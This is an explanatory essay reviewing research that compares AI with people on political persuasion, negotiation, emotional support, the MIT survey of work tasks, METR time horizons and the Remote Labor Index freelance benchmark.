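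In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements had statistically indistinguishable effects. They ran a similar test in August 2025 with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4. On in-state college tuition eligibility for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5.

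A conversation takes more of someone's attention than a 30- to 60-second video, so the comparison doesn't measure skill alone. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence made it less persuasive, which suggests that the best instructions vary between models.

### Do survey results matter outside the survey?

Much of the persuasive effect fades with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later study had a longer follow-up, with a median of ten months for its first two experiments. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

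The AI was still ahead of people after the effects faded, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, which makes the advantage much less useful. A campaign could respond by talking to voters just before an election or by talking to them repeatedly, but nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The effect lasted ten months, which would be odd if participants had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test with real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new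 donation.

The objection that participants were paid to be there is harder to answer. In the 2025 experiments people could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and on average they stayed for seven. They evidently found the conversation tolerable once it had started, but voters might not start one without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute political discussion is difficult to arrange outside a paid survey. For mass persuasion, the number of people who listen may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

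These experiments also used text between strangers, so no one had the trust that a listener already places in a friend or family doctor. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Knowing might matter less here than it did for fiction, since earlier research found that an AI label did not make political messages less persuasive.

### Negotiation

Negotiation also has a natural score, but it depends on the opponent. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private deals and then move at the same time. Cicero combined a language model with a program that planned its moves. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

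Players rarely do well at Diplomacy without allies, so Cicero must have negotiated at least adequately. But a good planner can win with mediocre negotiation, and the total score doesn't separate planning skill from negotiating skill.

Pure bargaining exercises remove most of that ambiguity. *PieArena* (2026) measures each side's surplus, meaning how much better the deal is than that side's best alternative. In one scenario, people and a language model divided a surplus of $200,000. The people got 39.7% on average, with a margin of error from 35.5% to 44.2%, which is entirely below an even split.

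In another scenario, Hire Talent, the people did better, averaging about 28,400 points against the model's 22,700. With 40 observations the margins of error overlap, so this could be a narrow human win or a draw. The model clearly beat people in one negotiation but not in the other, a difference that an average over both scenarios would hide.

Equal scores can also come from very different behaviour. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a game in which GPT-4o could match the surplus that people achieved. People tended to look for fair exchanges, while GPT-4o made concessions to get its offers accepted. Such concessions might work well in a short game against strangers but badly with a supplier who learns over several years that the buyer always gives way.

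More capable models don't reliably get better deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models bargain as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. A model's developer was a more reliable predictor of whether it gained than its general capability was. Qwen's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

How patient the agent was instructed to be had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. A user could therefore move an agent from below a human negotiator's level to above it, or back, by changing a sentence in its prompt. There is not yet a curve of negotiation skill against compute like the one for persuasion.

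### Emotional support

AI scores well above the average person on written tests of emotional understanding. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on five standard tests. The models averaged 81% and humans averaged 56%, though the human figure came from the tests' original validation studies.

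AI also writes comforting messages well. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports experiments in which outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI's short empathic replies scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than humans', which would place the typical AI reply above about 71% of human ones.

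The person receiving the support may judge it differently. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. An experiment that lets everyone choose their partner would not show this, and could make AI look better than people even in a population where many prefer a person.

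Over longer periods, the advantage can disappear. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Each was assigned one daily activity for two weeks: texting another student they didn't know, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' moods compared with journaling, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than journaling did.

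The students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks giving support may help people feel less lonely, and a chatbot doesn't need any. If so, a more empathetic chatbot wouldn't help much. First-year students also have plenty of people around them, and the researchers suggest a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

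AI came closer to human helpers in a clinical trial, where its job was narrower. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports on 263 adults who took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy or were in comparison groups. Some received weekly written feedback from human therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training. Others received feedback that an AI drafted and a psychologist checked, without ever changing a message.

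Symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups, but that doesn't establish parity. Hlynsson and colleagues had set a margin in advance, like the one suggested for the Turing test, that allowed AI to be up to 3.32 points worse on a 68-point anxiety scale. The result's range of uncertainty ran from 3.6 points in one direction to 5.9 in the other, so the trial could not rule out a difference larger than that margin. It had stopped early with little more than half the planned participants.

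Test scores and single replies might not predict success over months, because a test question supplies all the relevant facts at once, whereas in a friendship or a course of therapy they come out over many conversations. The helper has to remember them and notice when things change. Unlike a test-taker, the helper also has to deal with the consequences of earlier advice.

The long-term evidence is thin, but most of it has found no lasting emotional benefit. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less. In the month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship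 with its users made them feel slightly better in the moment than one that avoided it. The benefit diminished with repeated use, and users' emotional and social health was no better at the end.

Use of AI for support could keep growing. In experiments, Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including people who had asked for a human. They then followed 981 people who talked to an AI every day for 28 days. When the conversations turned personal, people's preferences moved towards AI and away from humans.

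## The MIT survey of work tasks: crashing waves or rising tides

Chess, conversation, fiction and persuasion each show how AI approached people on one kind of task, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of tasks. Researchers from the MIT FutureTech group asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers to text-based tasks from nearly every occupation in the United States. They concluded that AI is improving gradually across the whole range of tasks. The data mostly support this for short written answers, but they are weaker evidence about the creative and social work behind those answers, and they can't show when jobs will change.

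### Two pictures of automation

Both metaphors in the study's title describe a success-duration curve, which relates how often AI succeeds at a task to how long the task takes a person. In "crashing waves", the curve is steep. AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, with a narrow band in between. Better models move that band towards longer tasks, and workers whose tasks it reaches see AI go from almost useless to almost perfect in a short time.

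In the "rising tides" picture, the curve is nearly flat, meaning that AI does only a little worse on long tasks than on short ones. Each new generation of models improves by a similar amount on tasks of all lengths. Few workers face a sudden shock, but most can't escape the effects by moving to longer or harder text-based tasks.

The usual reason for expecting a steep curve is that the chances of success at each step multiply, as with the 20 shots of the animated film. If a ten-hour task is like ten one-hour tasks that must all succeed, an AI that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of ten-hour tasks.

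### What the workers rated

Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the database of occupations that Frey and Osborne had used. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for each of these tasks, containing all the information needed to do it. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

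The scenarios vary a lot in how long they take. In one that takes about five minutes, a restaurant's till has broken and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five. Another takes four hours and involves a presentation on a late software project. A third takes a week and involves designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

Five of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and first had to confirm that the scenario was realistic and representative. They then scored the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task takes. This produced 60,845 ratings. Scores from 1 to 3 mean the answer isn't useful, and scores from 4 to 6 mean it needs editing.

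| Score | Meaning | Answers with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27% |

The study's main results count a score of 7 as success, which is a lower standard than most people mean by human level. If human level means matching an average worker, the bar is a score of 8, which the models reached about half the time. Using 8 instead of 7 lowers the success rate only modestly, since about one answer in ten scored exactly 7.

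In the restaurant bill task, a single mistake can be enough to fail. Two of the bills split a plate of calamari at its happy hour price of $6, down from $12, so each should include $3. One model charged $6 on both but got the rest of the arithmetic right. Mertens and colleagues give this as an example of a bad answer.

### A nearly flat curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the ratings with a logistic model:

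$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the time the task takes a person, in minutes, and $\alpha+\beta\log_{10}T$ is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. $\alpha$ is the log-odds for a one-minute task, and $\beta$ is the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the curve is flat.

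For all models and tasks together, $\alpha$ is 1.02 and $\beta$ is −0.27, which gives a predicted success rate of 68% for tasks that take ten minutes, 63% for one hour, 57% for eight hours and 53% for 40 hours.

That is a small decline. If mistakes accumulated independently, as in the film example, a fall from 60% to 53% would mean that a task ten times as long had only about 23% more chances to go wrong. Either long text-based tasks don't require every step to be right, or the raters missed most of the wrong steps.

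### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence for a steep curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures an agent's time horizon. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures each task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve like the one above. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or $10^{-\alpha/\beta}$ minutes in our notation.

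The name "time horizon" is a little misleading. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also may not be able to do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
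|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November 2026, METR published an update that used longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the recent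 doubling time at 3.6 months, although most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Mertens and colleagues fitted their own model to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope for text-based work. The table shows how an AI's success rate changes from 60% as tasks get longer.

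| Assumption | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based work tasks, slope −0.27 | 53% | 47% |
| METR's software tasks, slope −1.08 | 34% | 15% |
| Independent steps that must all succeed | 0.6% | Practically 0% |

The contrast may be larger for a single model. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% one, which implies a slope of about −2. The −1.08 slope is probably flatter because it pools many models of different ability.

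A time horizon is not a useful measure when the curve is as flat as the one for text-based work. The line that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the leading models gives a model released in August 2025 a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 hours but an 80% horizon of about three minutes. The 1,000 hours is far beyond the longest tasks in the survey, so it is not evidence that the model can do half a year of work.

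Even for software, a time horizon can jump without any jump in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, requires a much larger improvement.

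The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

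### Creative and social occupations

Creative and social occupations don't stand out in the survey. Frey and Osborne expected this work to be automated last, so these occupations should stand out if the old bottlenecks still apply. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each group's slope to its average success rate.

| Occupations | Success rate | Slope | Success on tasks ten times as long |
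|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | −0.18 | 53% |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | −0.24 | 56% |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | −0.15 | 57% |
| Sales | 62.6% | −0.18 | 58% |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 56% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | −0.29 | 48% |

AI did slightly better on tasks from the arts and media than on tasks from computing, though the computing tasks were longer on average. Personal care has the steepest slope of the 22 groups, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the slopes with much confidence, and in about half the groups the slope could be zero.

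However, the scenarios had to be answerable by a text-only model, which changes social tasks a great deal. One O\*NET task is to help students who are struggling with their coursework. In the scenario, a student with dyslexia has an essay due tomorrow, and the model has to outline how it would run a 30-minute video call. A good outline is useful, but the tutor still has to notice when the student is lost, and may have to abandon the outline. The survey measured the planning of the lesson but left out the student's responses, which are what make tutoring a social task.

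Similarly, the survey covers a set designer's or a musician's work only where it involves text, so the 57.4% describes briefs, plans, scripts and similar documents better than it describes finished films or songs.

Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group, 69%, but that figure reflects the written part of the work, not the physical repairs.

### The trend from 2024 to 2025, and the projection for 2030

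To measure progress over time, Mertens and colleagues used the leading models from each quarter and added the release date to the equation. If $R$ is the number of years between January 2023 and a model's release, the fitted line is

$$\text{log-odds of success} = 0.438 - 0.308\,\log_{10}T + 0.411\,R$$

For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the MIT survey gives a success rate of about 60% for models from the second quarter of 2024 and 71% for models from the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths, success rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

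Gains in log-odds convert directly into chess rating points. A gain of 0.411 a year equals about 71 points, somewhat faster than the 50 points a year that Andy Jones gives for chess computers. At 0.411 a year, the success rate on a task of fixed length would take nearly 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Extending the trend to 2030 gives success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks, depending on their length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average employee's and 78% to 91% for better-than-average work. These are long extrapolations from six quarters of data. At the end of that period, the fitted success rate was still below 80% on nearly all the tasks, so the shape of the curve near 100% is mostly an assumption, although Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different formula.

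The MIT researchers describe their projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power might slow. At the end of 2026, that bound looks doubtful. METR's time horizons have kept doubling at least as fast as in 2024 and 2025, so the trend has not slowed on the tasks with newer data. If text-based work has kept pace, success rates in 2030 could be higher than projected.

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025. For a model released in November 2026, the fitted line predicts a success rate of about 81% on 90-minute tasks, but Mertens and colleagues have not published ratings to test this. The available evidence comes from harder tests with higher standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That is compatible with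 81%, since work that is barely sufficient counts as a success in the survey, and the models are given all the background that an Epoch employee has to know or find.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Counting only usable designs would have missed this progress, because the count would have stayed at zero.

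High reliability is much further off than the 50% figures suggest. In the MIT survey, the task length at which leading models succeeded 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes. According to Faisal, Naam, a writer and investor, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 and nine minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate these horizons by factors of 33 and 41. The companies' data cover different work and newer models, so the similarity to the survey's five minutes may be partly coincidental. Still, both sets of results suggest that people can't yet hand over much messy work without checking it.

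### Does a flat curve mean gradual progress?

The slope of the success-duration curve measures how much success differs between short and long tasks at one moment. It doesn't determine how fast success on any particular task rises. In the equation for progress over time, that speed depends on the coefficient of the release date, 0.411, and not on the slope, −0.308. Success could in principle rise overnight across all text-based work even if the curve is flat, or slowly enough to give every worker a decade to prepare even if it is steep.

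If the curve is steep, AI reaches human level on five-minute tasks years before it does on week-long ones, but if the curve is flat, it reaches human level on both at about the same time. In that case, workers who do long tasks get little extra warning from watching AI take over short ones.

METR's figures suggest that even the "waves" in software would take years to rise. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, success on a software task of fixed length would take about four years to go from 10% to 90% with a slope of −1.08, or a little over two years with a slope of −2. That is several times faster than the survey's 11 years, but slow enough for people to notice the change as it happens.

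The better evidence for gradual progress is that models from 2025 did better than models from 2023 and 2024 at every task length, while the slope of the curve stayed almost the same (−0.28 and −0.27). When Mertens and colleagues fitted each quarter separately, the results stayed close to the overall trend and showed no sudden jump in success, although they had only six quarters of data.

The average success rate can also rise smoothly even if success on each task jumps suddenly. Each task in the survey had at most two scenarios and ten ratings, far too few to show how AI performance on that task changed over time. If AI went suddenly from failure to success on every task, but at different times over several years, the survey would show the same gentle rise. METR's data suggest that something like this happens. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5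 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Progress could therefore look gradual across the economy but sudden to a person who specialises in a single task.

The curve may be flatter partly because of how the survey measured task times. Its raters reported times from experience, while METR mostly timed people. Random errors in those reports would flatten the curve, because some tasks that look long would really be short. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Errors of that size seem unlikely, so mistaken durations probably explain some of the difference but not most of it. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks also explains little, since it only changed the slope to −0.99.

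The 700-word limit on answers is less clearly a problem than it first appears. Most answers were well under the limit, and if it had hurt the models, it should have hurt them most on long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper.

I would put more weight on what the raters could check.

The survey's raters judged whole answers, but only by reading them. A waiter can see at once that a bill charges too much for calamari, but nobody can tell from 700 words whether a nine-month leadership programme will reduce staff turnover. Raters may therefore pass a plausible plan that a year of experience would show to be flawed. Software tests are stricter because the program has to run. But agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole, as the survey's raters did, instead of relying on automatic tests.

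The scenarios also supplied every relevant fact, which removes much of what makes long tasks hard. In real work, people have to find out which facts matter, open the right files, and go back to colleagues when the answers conflict. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. The survey didn't include repeated dealings with people, where chatbots' advantage in emotional support tended to disappear. It is therefore good evidence of broad, fairly steady progress in written answers, but it doesn't show how steep the curve would be for a month of work with other people.

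### Why jobs can change suddenly when tasks change slowly

More than a third of the tasks in O\*NET failed the survey's first screen because a language model would save little or no time on them. Any job that includes one of these tasks still needs a person, however well AI does the rest.

Economists describe some jobs as chains with weak links, because the product is worth little unless every task gets done. Suppose a copywriter's job consists of ten equally long tasks, including talking to the client, and AI takes them over one at a time, at almost no cost. The price of copy then falls in proportion to the human time it still requires. The number of copywriters depends on how much copy clients buy at the lower price.

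| Tasks AI has taken over | Output per copywriter | Copywriters, if clients' total spending stays the same | Copywriters, if clients want the same amount of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | No copywriter needed | 0 | 0 |

If clients keep spending the same total, they buy twice as much copy when the price halves, and every copywriter keeps working. Employment stays at 100 through nine rounds of automation, then falls to zero when the tenth task is automated. This sudden drop can happen even if AI improved as slowly at the tenth task as at the others. Lamplighters were in a similar position while each lamp still had a switch on its post. If clients instead want a fixed amount of copy, employment falls by the same number with each task automated.

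Pay can rise or fall long before employment changes. Mertens and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson (2025), who argue that the direction depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the routine parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise and may pay better. If it does the expert parts, more people can do the remaining work, and wages may fall.

Checking the AI's work creates another threshold. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and the employee redoes the task whenever the AI has failed. The employee then spends an average of 39 minutes per task at a success rate of 60%, and 18 minutes at 95%. Now suppose that a mistake which reaches the customer costs the firm as much as six hours of the employee's pay. Checking everything is cheaper than checking nothing only while the success rate is below 95%. Once the rate passes that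 point, the firm saves money by no longer checking, and the employee's time on the task drops from 18 minutes to zero.

These thresholds differ between firms. A mistake in a hospital leaflet does more harm than one in a product description, and Mertens and colleagues note that fitting AI into a firm's existing systems can be expensive, especially for smaller firms. If firms each change suddenly but on different dates, the overall decline can still be gradual, as it was when tractors replaced horses farm by farm. The decline would be more abrupt if most firms were waiting for AI to master the same last task. For designers and social workers, that task may well be one the survey had to leave out, such as working with the same client for several months.

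## The Remote Labor Index: paid design, video and audio projects

The MIT survey covered the briefs and plans that designers and musicians write, but not the videos, images and songs they produce. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests these finished products. Its projects are real freelance jobs, most of which involve visual or audio work, and human judges decide whether a client would accept an AI agent's version. They judged the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of projects at launch and 41.3% in November 2026. Agents still fail most of these projects, but they are improving much faster than AI did in the MIT survey.

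### From brief to verdict

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including animation, product design, architecture, game development and audio production. The projects had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Half took 11.5 hours or less, but a few took much longer, up to 450 hours.

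Each project consists of a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. In one project, the agent has to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recording of the voiceover. The agent must plan the scenes, draw them in a flat two-dimensional style and animate them in time with the voice.

A judge reads the brief, watches the professional's advertisement and then the agent's, and chooses one of three verdicts:

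1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work, because it meets the brief less well than the professional's or is much lower in quality.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides the verdict. At launch they took about 11 minutes on average, and they could stop early once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They were supposed to overlook any minor flaw in the agent's work that the professional's version shared. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

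When the index launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what appears to be the same tree-care project. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published frames from attempts by three newer models, whose animation was smoother and matched the voiceover better. Even the version by Anthropic's Fable 5 was not good enough for a client to accept, so the project counted as a failure in both years and the improvement did not raise the automation rate. Fable 5 also failed a brief to redesign an engagement ring. Its ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

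The few successes at launch were mostly creative projects, contrary to what Frey and Osborne would have predicted. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed logos. The agent Manus passed with two Halloween advertisements for Facebook. An image or sound generator can do much of this work in one step, whereas an animated advertisement has many parts that must fit together.

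### The record so far

The table shows the best agent at launch and some later results. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which all match whole numbers of projects out of 240. The last column expresses each automation rate as a gap on the chess rating scale, counting a pass as a win.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
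| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | −636 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | −545 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | −470 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | −417 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | −290 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | −232 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | −228 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | −61 |

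Fable 5 has two published scores, 16.1% and a later 15.8%. Clark (2026) gives the first in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The first score is 35 passes out of 218, and the second is 38 out of 240. The Center probably assessed the other 22 projects afterwards, and Fable 5 passed three of them.

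The November figures come from Anthropic's published comparison of its new model with others, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The comparison doesn't include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models don't always score higher. On the leaderboard Scale Labs had published by July, Gemini 3 Pro passed only 1.25% of projects, fewer than several older systems.

The judges at launch agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every pass themselves, which is more reassuring. Two of them rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no project that the judges had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrong-failure rate as high as 5.8%, more than twice the share of projects on which Manus passed.

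Only ten of the projects are public, so outsiders can't check much of this. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". When Epoch AI has enough information for a verdict, it grades a benchmark as verified or flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Ranking agents that nearly all fail

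An automation rate near zero is a poor way to compare agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two projects and Manus passed six, so a little luck could have changed their order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had judges compare two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to something a client would accept, or the better one if both were acceptable. They used these choices to calculate Elo scores, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000.

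| Agent at launch | Automation rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

Manus's 98-point Elo lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means judges should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. ChatGPT agent has a slightly higher Elo score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it passed three projects and Sonnet passed five. Unlike the automation rate, an Elo score can improve when an agent makes a better advertisement that still isn't good enough to pass.

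Elo is also less sensitive than the automation rate to a few lucky passes. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two software set-ups. Its automation rate was twice as high in one as in the other, a difference of only two projects, but its Elo scores were five points apart.

Elo is less useful for predicting how much work a client would accept. Manus's score of 509, against the professionals' 1,000, corresponds under the usual formula to passing 5.6% of projects, more than double its actual rate. The method fits a single number to all of an agent's comparisons, most of which are with other agents.

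The professionals' score of 1,000 is also a low bar for human level. Since a pass counts as a win over the professional, an agent would reach about 1,000 by passing half the projects. Few freelancers could stay in business if clients rejected half their work. A better standard would be the pass rate of a second freelancer given the same briefs, but the RLI doesn't include that comparison.

### Is the rise a jump?

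The leading automation rate has doubled about every three months. This can't last, because two more doublings would take it from 41% to 165%. An S-curve is more plausible, with slow growth near 0% and 100% and fast growth in between, like a chess player's expected score against a fixed opponent as the player's rating rises.

Whether Fable 5.2 looks like a jump depends on which of these quantities you look at. The leading rate rose by about 13 percentage points in the eight months to July, then by 25 points in the next four months. At the earlier pace, the 25-point gain would have taken 15 months instead of four, so by AI Impacts' method Fable 5.2 was 11 months ahead of the trend.

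The jump is much smaller when measured in rating points. The leader's rating rose 346 points in the first eight months, or about 43 a month, and 229 points in the next four. At the earlier pace, the second gain would have taken a little over five months. Fable 5.2 was only about a month ahead of that pace, so most of the apparent jump comes from the shape of the S-curve.

The starting point is uncertain, though. If the 240 projects are like a random sample of similar work, Manus's true rate could have been from about 1% to 5%. Across that range, Fable 5.2 could be anything from slightly behind the earlier trend to about five months ahead of it. Even five months is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

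The rise is very fast, even if it is smooth. The leading agent gained 575 Elo points in about a year, roughly eight times the yearly gain in the MIT survey. Freelancers who judged agents by their results in early 2026 had little warning, even though the agents' Elo scores were already rising.

### Better tools and bigger budgets

Some of the gain came from changes in how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the agents. Brand and Burnham thought the first evaluations probably underestimated the models, which had an hour per project and little of the software that professionals use. Some agents also had to use a separate video generator that often garbled text.

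By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. A second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

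A larger budget alone would probably have made little difference at launch. Most agents could already spend up to $30 per project, but the average attempt cost $2.34 and none reached the limit. Agents stopped early because they overrated their own work. The critic prompted them to keep working, so a larger budget could improve the result.

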